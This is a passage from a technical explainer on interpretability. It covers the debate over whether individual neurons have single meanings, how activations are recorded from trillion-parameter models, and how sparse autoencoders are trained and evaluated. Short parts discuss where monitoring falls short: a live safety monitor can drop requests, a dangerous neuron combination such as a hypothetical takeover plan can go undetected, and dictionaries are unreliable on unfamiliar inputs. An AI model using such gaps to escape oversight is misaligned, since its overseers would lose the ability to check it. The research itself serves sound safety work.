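Cammarata also disputes the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons in the next layer. He says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no second published example. He blames the architecture for InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neurons were interpretable. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements, with the same model size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one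 for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. In the crowded toy models of the previous section, by contrast, unrelated features shared neurons. If other researchers reproduce his result, it will be strong evidence against arbitrary packing in image classifiers of this type.

For language models, his main explanation is what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron begins by detecting one pattern and adds others during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In other cases, the patterns have a hidden common factor. *I Can See Everything* (2026), a review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes his example of a neuron for "pr" that also responded to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses,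 he found that they also contained "pr" words.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata classified about 90% of neuron poles as having one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He also went back to GPT-2 XL, where about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times article.

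| Year of study | Model | Unit | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | neuron | a short explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | neuron | one main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | neuron pole | one main job | about 90% |

*I Can See Everything* objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The middle row shows a rise from 1.7% to 70% for GPT-2 XL, a model that has not changed since 2019. The whole rise must therefore come from better tools and a different standard, since sampling error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way. The 2023 test required an explanation to predict how active the neuron would be, whereas a judge can recognise a neuron's main function without being able to predict its activations. Nobody has published the share of GPT-2 XL neurons that would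 pass the 2023 test with 2026 tools, a figure that would separate the effect of the tools from that of the standard.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the new standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "iy" neuron illustrates the difficulty. Its history explains how "do it yourself" came to share a neuron with "iy", but someone who knows only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict the longer phrase, so an accurate description has to list both.

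Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He cares less about the exact percentages than about why things share a neuron. If the reasons are usually intelligible, researchers can study the network as it is, and a neuron with three related meanings just needs a longer description. This position is reasonable, but more modest than the essay's title.

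### The technical paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the companion paper that the essay promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They avoid part of the argument over meaning by classifying what a neuron does in the computation. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then group similar cases into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The researchers agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

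They also tested how much the weaker activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero. This raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.9%. The result supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, where neurons are also easiest to describe. But an average can hide larger errors on unusual text.

Their descriptions of neurons passed several tests. Given only a neuron's description, a model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy because the comparison is with random text. The description "American states" would probably be enough to pick out the passages for a neuron that responds to Colorado, even though it would wrongly predict that the neuron also responds to Utah. A harder test switched the neuron off and replaced it with activations simulated from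 the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The researchers' agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were badly wrong.

Cammarata had written that results were similar in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and that the companion paper would give more detail. The model in the paper's abstract has about one eightieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that all of the paper's sparsity figures come from that one model.

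The reply extends the sparsity test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons required fell with size in all four families of dense models, for instance from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But the number required per token rose about twentyfold over the same range. Someone explaining a single prediction would therefore have to examine far more neurons in the larger model, even if each one were perfectly clear.

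If 2–4% of Kimi K3's roughly 253 million expert neurons could not be explained, that would be 5 to 10 million neurons. A neuron's description can also miss rare modes, because it can only cover behaviour that appeared in the text researchers used to study the neuron. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, and asks what prompts researchers should use for that. The appendix of the Goodfire paper describes a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, which is harmless but which a smaller sample could easily miss.

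### Single-meaning neurons and distributed concepts

Even if the most optimistic estimate is right and every neuron has one clear meaning, concepts could still be patterns over many neurons. For example, if three neurons detect V shapes, fur and wheels, a cat produces the pattern (1, 1, 0) and a car produces (1, 0, 1), but no single neuron stands for cats. These same patterns stood for dog and Paris in the opening example of a distributed code. The only difference is that each neuron now has a name that predicts its response to new inputs.

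Cammarata's rereading therefore explains the cat-and-car neuron, but it does not make the code local. With 100 such neurons, we could choose five in about 75 million ways, and we could not tell from a complete list of 100 descriptions which of those combinations represent concepts in the model. Arora and colleagues' circuit is a small example, with two neurons in its "Texas" group and three in its "say Austin" group.

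Nanda makes a similar objection. As the Hindustan Times article puts it, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Kimi K3 runs about 4.5 million expert neurons for each token, or roughly ten trillion pairs, so nobody can check the combinations one at a time. Tracing reduces the number by following only strong influences on a particular output, but it could catch a dangerous combination only on a prompt where that combination is active.

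Cammarata expects understanding to become easier as more of the network is mapped, because each neuron's explanation must agree with those of its neighbours. He argues that researchers should treat a concept such as deception as only a starting point and look at the smaller parts that contribute to it. On this view, an explanation is stated in terms of neurons but consists of the circuits between them. This is plausible, but he calls the stronger claim, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

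The residual stream presents a different problem, because it has no neurons and there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. The hundredfold difference between circuits of neurons and circuits of MLP outputs shows the practical effect. Knowing every neuron would help, but information can also pass from one attention head to another without activating a neuron that represents it. RelP holds the attention weights constant, so a neuron circuit traced with it does not explain why a head attended to "Dallas".

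The residual stream could contain superposition even if each neuron represented only one concept. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post that distinguishes the two ideas, quotes Elhage and colleagues as saying that the best validation of their toy models was agreement with the polysemanticity seen in real networks. If Cammarata is right, this agreement supports the toy models less than it seemed to. The measurements of token vectors at the output layer do not depend on neurons, so they are unaffected.

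Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also expects that neurons alone won't be enough to explain these models. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, he described MLP blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable. But he predicted that the residual stream would need a method that finds meaningful subspaces, and that attention would need one that breaks up the parameters.

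## Recording activations from a trillion-parameter model

Researchers first need a large collection of vectors from the residual stream, whatever units they choose for it. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a sparse autoencoder on a smaller model, but training one on Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, takes billions. Goodfire recorded one layer's vectors for 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia.

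Recording the activations would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second, the rate Goodfire gives as an example of a naive approach. The company therefore used an inference server, software that schedules many requests at once to keep a group of GPUs busy. It chose SGLang, an open-source server, and added recording code to its own copy.

An inference server first reads the prompt, processing many tokens together (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode), which is much slower. Goodfire skipped decode by preparing the model's responses in advance and feeding them back as part of the prompt. A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so prefill should give the same vectors as the original generation, apart from rounding.

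### Why one cannot simply save the tensors

On a small model, a researcher can attach a hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer, and save the layer's output as a tensor (an array of numbers) with one row per token. On an inference server, those rows are harder to match to the text they came from. Continuous batching joins tokens from whichever requests are waiting into one long tensor, and chunked prefill splits a long prompt across several passes. Suppose a server can process seven tokens per pass (real limits are far higher) and receives documents A, B and C, with 3, 6 and 5 tokens.

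| Pass | Rows of the tensor | Document | Token positions in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | A | 1–3 |
| 1 | 4–7 | B | 1–4 |
| 2 | 1–2 | B | 5–6 |
| 2 | 3–7 | C | 1–5 |

Row 2 of the second pass belongs to B's sixth token, because four of B's tokens went through in the first pass. The recording code has to match every row to its token this way. A mistake would be easy to miss, since a sparse autoencoder trains only on the vectors and would learn just as well if they were mislabelled. The error would show up later, when someone looked up the text that activates a latent and found the wrong words.

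The model's size also makes activations harder to record. Goodfire splits each layer across eight GPUs, so each GPU computes only part of the layer's result, and a tensor saved before the GPUs combine their parts is incomplete. Afterward, all eight GPUs hold the same vector, so saving it from each one would store eight copies. Goodfire records the residual stream just after the MLP block's output is added to it, when the vector is complete. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin released through a UK government GitHub account for the inference server vLLM, also saves the complete vector, but from only one GPU in each group.

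Goodfire also did not use CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations. Prerecording makes it hard to include code that decides during the run what to save. CUDA graphs mainly speed up decode, so omitting them slows a recording run very little if the run uses only prefill.

### From the GPU to the disk

If the GPU had to wait for each tensor to reach the CPU, the run would slow down drastically. Goodfire's version separates the two jobs:

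1. The GPU copies the tensor into a reserved buffer in its own memory and continues with the model's computation.
2. The server adds a small record to a queue. The record holds the copy's location, information about its tokens, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A CPU thread waits for the signal and moves the tensor into pinned memory, a region of CPU memory that stays in place so that the GPU can transfer data to it directly.
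4. A second CPU thread splits the tensor into documents, labels each piece with its document, token offset and chunk number, compresses it and writes it to disk.

The buffers absorb short delays, but they eventually fill up if the disk writes data more slowly, on average, than the model produces it. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a similar path for live services. When the buffers are full, the operator can have the system either pause the model until there is room or stop recording some requests, either the newest ones or those that don't match a chosen pattern. A pause only lengthens an overnight recording, but a live safety monitor that drops requests might miss one it needed to catch.

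The slowdown from recording activations depends heavily on how much one records. In Yu and colleagues' prefill tests, recording at a small set of points slowed the model by 13–32%. Recording at all 325 points, including attention patterns, made the run take about seven to eight times as long. Their end-to-end tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they do not show how much recording would slow Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire avoided most of the slowdown by recording a single layer.

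### Speed and storage

Goodfire reports a rate of 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. With ten nodes, the time for the whole recording is

3,000,000,000 / (14,000 × 10) ≈ 21,400 seconds ≈ 6 hours

Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would take closer to a week. These throughput figures are the company's own, and it doesn't name the GPU model. For a rough comparison, a benchmark in vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* guide ran the same model on eight H200 GPUs and completed 1.25 to 1.57 requests per second, each with 8,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, for a total of 15,000–19,000 tokens per second. The benchmark included decode and recorded no activations, but it suggests that Goodfire's rate is realistic.

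The storage estimate is based on the *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card, which lists the same layer count, width and expert count as Kimi K2. At two bytes per number, the activations for 3 billion tokens take up the following space before compression.

| What is stored | Numbers per token | Space for 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer | 7,168 | 43 TB |
| Residual stream after all 61 layers | 437,248 | 2,600 TB |
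| Neurons in the selected experts, 60 layers | 983,040 | 5,900 TB |
| Which experts the router selected, 60 layers | 480 | 2.9 TB |

Goodfire's data for a single layer took up about 33 TB, so compression saved roughly a quarter. At the same ratio, all 61 layers would fill about 2 petabytes, and Kimi K3's 93 layers would fill about 3 petabytes. Speed is also a problem. At 14,000 tokens per second, one layer produces 0.2 GB of uncompressed data per second on each node, and 61 layers would produce 12 GB.

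Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on its 3 billion vectors, then showed that turning some of the autoencoder's latents up or down changed the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. The company does not report the layer number, dictionary size or reconstruction error. Its account therefore shows that recording at this scale is feasible, but not how much of the activation the dictionary captures.

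*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two dictionaries that Goodfire released in 2025 for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. One came from general reasoning text and the other from mathematics. Few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the examples that activate each latent most strongly. Anyone can use these to see what a latent responds to in the recorded text, but testing it on new text requires running the model.

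### Experiments on a shared model

Few research groups have ten nodes of eight GPUs. For *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. They built two tools to make larger models accessible. NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing activations, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large open models loaded for many researchers to share.

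In one NNsight example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one MLP block to 10, which changes the model's next word from "truth" to "lie". NNsight first converts the researcher's code into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and where they read from or write to the model. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF, which passes it to every GPU that holds part of the model. The GPUs carry out the operations as the model runs, and NDIF returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

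Several people can safely share one copy of the model because each graph affects only its own run and cannot alter the stored parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, Anthropic's internal system, which gives each user a separate copy because it lets researchers run arbitrary code. Sending the experiment to the model also avoids moving large activations over a network. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of their tests, downloading Goodfire's 33 TB would take more than six days.

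The largest model on NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* page is Llama 3.1 405B, which the 2024 paper also describes. NDIF may now serve a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. NDIF's *Get Started* page mentions DeepSeek-R1 models without giving their sizes, but a third-party copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* page lists the full 671-billion-parameter version. The copy also lists a node of eight H200 GPUs, the same hardware on which vLLM ran Kimi K2 Thinking, so NDIF could probably host a trillion-parameter model, although that model would take up its largest node.

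Access is free, but only researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator may use the publicly funded computers, according to NDIF's *The Fabric* page. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart, which began with a pilot study of 16 researchers.

Groups with their own machines can already work at this scale. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four nodes. This kind of study needs very little storage because it can discard each vector once the probes have scored it.

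### Experts, long contexts and agents

In a mixture-of-experts model, the residual stream after a layer does not directly show which experts contributed to it. Recording the router's choices takes less than a tenth of the space needed for one layer's vectors (last row of the storage table). Getting enough examples for each expert is harder. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would process one token in 48. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would then appear 300 times in the whole recording, but only about six times in any one expert. Real routers distribute tokens unevenly, so a concept may be concentrated in a few experts and absent from the rest.

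Recording can also change the computation slightly. Yu and colleagues found that saving the queries and keys of a small Qwen3 model altered its output at 16-bit precision, because the extra step prevented the compiler from merging operations. Recording at most other points, including those in the residual stream, left the output identical. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference could send a token to a different expert when two experts' scores are nearly tied.

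For a fixed number of tokens, longer documents provide less variety. Kimi K2 Thinking accepts up to 256K tokens (262,144), and 3 billion tokens would make up only about 11,400 documents of that length. The chat conversations in one of Yu and colleagues' datasets average 760 tokens, so 3 billion tokens would cover nearly 4 million of them. Three hundred examples of a rare feature are much less informative if they all come from two or three documents.

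The number of attention scores grows with the square of the document's length. For one full-length document, each head computes about 34 billion scores. Storing them for all 64 heads in each of the 61 layers would take about 270 TB, eight times as much as Goodfire's entire recording. Fast attention code never writes out the full table of scores, so saving them would also require changing that code. In practice, a researcher would recompute the scores for a few heads and positions of interest.

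Agents are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser, and their transcripts are often long. Moonshot AI claims, in a model card that FriendliAI reposted, that Kimi K2 Thinking can work coherently through 200–300 tool calls in a row. Such a transcript can be replayed through prefill without calling the tools again, because their results are already in the text. But the replay must contain exactly the tokens that the model originally processed, including its earlier reasoning.

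Many of those tokens may be web pages or program output rather than the model's own words, so the recording should label the source of each one. Labels alone may not be enough. Goodfire found that the set of active latents in DeepSeek R1 changed sharply between the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, but the first change did not coincide with the formal start of the reasoning. Attempts to steer R1 worked only after it had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 treats this opening as part of the prompt. A study that sampled only the first few tokens of R1's reasoning would therefore give a misleading picture of it.

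### What to store and what to recompute

The 33 TB that hold one layer for 3 billion tokens could instead hold all 61 layers for 49 million tokens. This would show how features develop through the model, but would include only about five examples of the feature that occurs once in ten million tokens. Saving activations for a random tenth of the tokens reduces storage but not GPU time, because the model must still process every token that later ones attend to. Stopping the run after the recorded layer saves time, since later layers cannot affect that layer's activations.

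A team that wants to study every layer can therefore record one layer at a time, train a dictionary on its vectors, and delete them before recording the next. Sixty-one runs of six hours each would take 15 days on ten nodes, or about eight days if each run stopped at the layer being recorded. The vectors would never take up more than 33 TB at once. The team would have to keep the original tokens, but these take up little space.

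The best recording point also depends on the purpose. Goodfire's point, after the MLP block, suits a dictionary of the residual stream. The vector just before the block is more useful for studying neurons, experts or transcoders. Because the block handles each position separately, that vector is enough to recompute the router's choice, the activations of all neurons in the chosen experts and the block's output. The experts in one layer of Kimi K2 have about 17 billion parameters, or 34 GB at two bytes each, which fits on a single large GPU. Storing 43 TB of these vectors would replace about 98 TB of neuron activations for that layer.

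All of this requires access to the parameters or cooperation from whoever holds them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that NDIF cannot serve closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but consider it technically feasible for the companies to offer the same kind of access. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a proposal for such a service, describes researchers probing a model "without taking custody of the weights". In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (March 2025), Bau, McGrath and colleagues argued that the American AI industry was falling behind foreign competitors by blocking this access. Companies have reason to be cautious, because large volumes of activations could help a competitor imitate a model. A service could limit how much each user may save, which would still allow many tests of specific claims but not a recording of 3 billion vectors.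 Under such limits, only the developer could build a large dictionary for a closed model, and outsiders could test the developer's explanations but not produce their own from the same data.

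## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions from the billions of activation vectors a team has recorded. These directions are the units into which the team splits each vector.

### The objective

If x is an activation vector, an SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a long list of latent activations, most of which should be zero. Each latent has a direction dᵢ, its column of W_dec. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of constants to reduce the average of

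L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation, and λ sets its weight. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this loss for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They included the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making the code any sparser.

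The opening section's example of four features in three neurons shows a complete pass. The encoder below detects any of the four features cleanly if it is the only one present and is at full strength, because the ReLU removes the negative readings that weighted sums alone would leave.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder weights | Constant | Output for dog (1, 1, 0) | Output for snow (1, 1, 1) | Output for dog and rain (1, 2, 1) |
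|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Paris | (1, 0, 1) | (½, −1, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rain | (0, 1, 1) | (−1, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| snow | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For the dog input, the decoder returns (1, 1, 0), so the reconstruction error is zero. With λ = 0.1, the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 1 × 1.41 = 0.14. For dog and rain together, the encoder mostly activates the snow feature. The decoder returns (2.5, 3, 2.5) instead of (1, 2, 1), so the squared error is 5.5.

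### Recovering more features than dimensions

Three numbers cannot normally determine four unknowns. The vector (1, 1, 1) could be snow at strength 1, or dog, Paris and rain at strength ½ each, or many mixtures of the two. The first explanation is the only one that uses a single feature. For (1, 2, 1), dog plus rain is the only combination without negative strengths. In both cases, we can identify the active features if we know that few are active and none has a negative strength.

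Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, generalizes this. According to Klindt and colleagues, one can recover a sparse code with high probability if

M > C × K log(N/K)

where M is the number of dimensions, N the number of possible features, K the largest number active at once and C a constant. With a million features and 100 active, K log(N/K) is about 920, compared with Kimi K2's width of 7,168. Doubling the number of possible features raises it only to 990, while doubling the number active raises it to 1,700. The constant is at least as important as these differences, so the formula is a better guide to growth than to whether a particular model meets the condition.

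The guarantee assumes that someone knows the feature directions and can search for the sparsest combination. In practice the directions are unknown, and the exact search is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Classic sparse coding alternates between approximately searching for each vector's code and updating the directions. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, which is much faster but less accurate.

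No choice of encoder weights can make the snow latent active for snow and inactive for the other two inputs, although a search would identify all three correctly. The vector for snow, (1, 1, 1), lies exactly halfway between the vector for dog alone, (1, 1, 0), and the vector for Paris and rain together, (1, 1, 2). At a halfway point, a weighted sum plus a constant equals the average of its values at the two ends. For the snow latent to be inactive at both ends, its value there must be zero or less, so its value for snow cannot be positive.

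In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe a framework in which theory about training explains why activations should be linear mixtures of features, sparse coding separates the mixtures, and behavioural tests then check whether people can interpret the results. Their 2025 preprint cites a proof that a one-step encoder cannot recover sparse codes optimally, and experiments in which adding a hidden layer to the encoder improved recovery.

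A stronger encoder is not always better. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several classic methods but chose a weaker encoder, partly on purpose. They worried that an elaborate search could find features that the model itself cannot detect, since each of its MLP neurons, like a simple encoder, applies only one weighted sum and a nonlinear function. This is a reasonable argument for using simple encoders to trace computation. It is a less convincing reason to accept missed features, because a transformer can refine its estimate of a feature over many layers while an SAE gets only one step.

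### TopK and JumpReLU

Penalising total activation makes active latents too weak, even when the right latents are active. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 and its true strength is 2. If its activation is f and the penalty has weight λ, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the activation is 1.8 instead of 2.

Two newer designs separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how strong they are. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent activations, a rule called TopK. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their total strength. The table shows the effect on two tokens, with k = 2 and all thresholds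 at 0.5.

| Encoder values before selection | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 |
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 | 2.0, 1.5, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |

TopK lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly, but every token gets the same number, however complicated it is. BatchTopK lets the number vary between tokens by keeping the largest activations across a batch. JumpReLU also lets it vary, but the number changes in jumps as the activation thresholds change, so training has to use an approximate gradient for the thresholds. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) consider JumpReLU slightly better overall. They train toward a chosen average number of active latents and penalize latents that are active too often. This penalty eliminated every latent active on more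 than 10% of tokens.

JumpReLU can be fragile. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire found this while trying to save memory. The target was 100 active latents per token, but training at full precision ended with 17, and the same recipe with parts of the optimizer's memory stored in 8 bits ended with 70. The training loss did not reveal the difference.

Large dictionaries also tend to contain dead latents, which don't activate on any token in a large sample, usually ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed, and almost no dead latents remained at the end of training. Some latents counted as dead may activate only rarely. A feature that occurs on average once in ten million tokens has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of that size.

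### From 512 neurons to production models

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. Many latents had clearer meanings than the neurons, but it was uncertain whether the method would work on a commercial model.

Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries, each of which averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents were very abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Increasing the activation of such latents changed Claude's behaviour in ways that fitted their apparent meaning.

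The share of dead latents rose with dictionary size, from 2% at 1 million latents to 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so the last eightfold increase in dictionary size only quadrupled their number. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. For example, Claude could list all of London's boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

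In 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, which is a large loss. The reconstructions preserve most of the model's ability, but much of what distinguishes GPT-4 from a weaker model may be in what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

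Public releases since then have covered more layers and models rather than using larger dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers every layer of seven Qwen models, including two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 35 billion parameters. Alibaba Cloud says these SAEs were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, a small fraction of what OpenAI used to train its SAE for GPT-4. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring latents, also lists SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.

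| Study | Model | Latents in one dictionary | Active per token | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 | at least 65% of variance |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | fixed by k | like a model with a tenth of the compute |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, up to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | varies with size and sparsity |
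| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35B | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | none in the release table |
| chanind-goodfire | Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 100 | about 81% of variance |

The percentages of variance can't be ranked against each other because they come from different models, layers and sparsity levels. Goodfire's dictionaries for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking remain the main evidence for models with several hundred billion parameters or more.

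### What a million latents cost

The encoder and decoder each need one number for every pair of a latent and a residual-stream dimension. At Kimi K2's width, a million latents therefore require

2 × 1,000,000 × 7,168 ≈ 14.3 billion parameters

for a single layer. That is close to the 17 billion in all the experts of one Kimi K2 layer. Dictionaries for all 61 layers would contain about 875 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model, and a dictionary with 34 million latents would need about 480 billion for one layer alone.

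Training needs extra memory because the optimizer keeps two running averages for every parameter. chanind-goodfire reduced memory use by storing each average in 8 bits and recomputing large intermediate results instead of keeping them. With these savings, a single H100 GPU could train a dictionary of just over a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Each step processed 4,096 tokens in about 0.78 seconds.

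At that speed, training on 3 billion tokens would take about a week. Kimi K2's residual stream is 3.1 times as wide, so the same training would take roughly 21 GPU-days and require at least two GPUs to have enough memory. By its own figures, Goodfire used about 20 GPU-days to record 3 billion vectors, so training one dictionary would take about as much GPU time as collecting its data. Both are small expenses for an AI company, but covering every layer, or retraining to compare sizes and random seeds, multiplies them.

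The million-latent test ran for only 200 steps, enough to show that training fits in memory but not that the dictionary would be good. Templeton and colleagues offer some guidance for training with more compute. In their tests, the loss fell as a power law with compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They caution that this loss is only a proxy for feature quality.

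### What reconstruction leaves out

If a dictionary explains 81% of the variance in a model's activations, its latents don't account for the other 19%. Two dictionaries that explain the same percentage can also raise the model's prediction error by different amounts when their reconstructions replace the original activations. McDougall and colleagues found roughly similar unexplained variance at different places in a layer, but replacing the residual stream raised prediction error more than replacing the output of an MLP or attention block. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed, while a block's output is only one of many contributions to it.

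McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some SAEs on a loss that also penalizes reconstructions for changing the model's next-token probabilities. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to suit an SAE that has already been trained. The model and SAE then work better together, but the SAE explains a slightly different model from the original.

Replacing one layer is also easier than replacing many. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReSAE* that SAEs trained separately on neighbouring layers can use latents to encode the same information, because the residual stream carries it forward. When they replaced several layers at once, they found interactions that single-layer results did not predict. So good scores on each of Kimi K2's 61 layers would not guarantee a good reconstruction of the whole model.

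Errors can also be much larger on unfamiliar activations. chanind-goodfire trained SAEs without the tokens at the start of each sequence, which have unusually large activation vectors, and then tested the SAEs on them. At full precision, the error on these tokens was 2.8 times the error on ordinary tokens for an SAE with 32,768 latents, and 17 times for one with 131,072. This test is deliberately severe, since one would normally include such tokens in training or handle them separately. Still, a larger dictionary did not make the SAE more reliable outside its training data, which is a concern if it will be used to monitor a model in new situations.

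### Splitting and absorption

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary for their one-layer model, some latents split into more specific ones. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 there were three, and with 16,384 there were more. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text. The model had learned to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data, which nobody had thought to look for.

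This feature splitting can therefore reveal real distinctions. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary summarises a much larger set of true features, and that the choice of dictionary size doesn't matter much. But in their own data, latents at one size could both split and merge at the next, so they didn't form a simple tree of ever finer categories. An SAE may also represent a curved feature with many directions that look like separate concepts.

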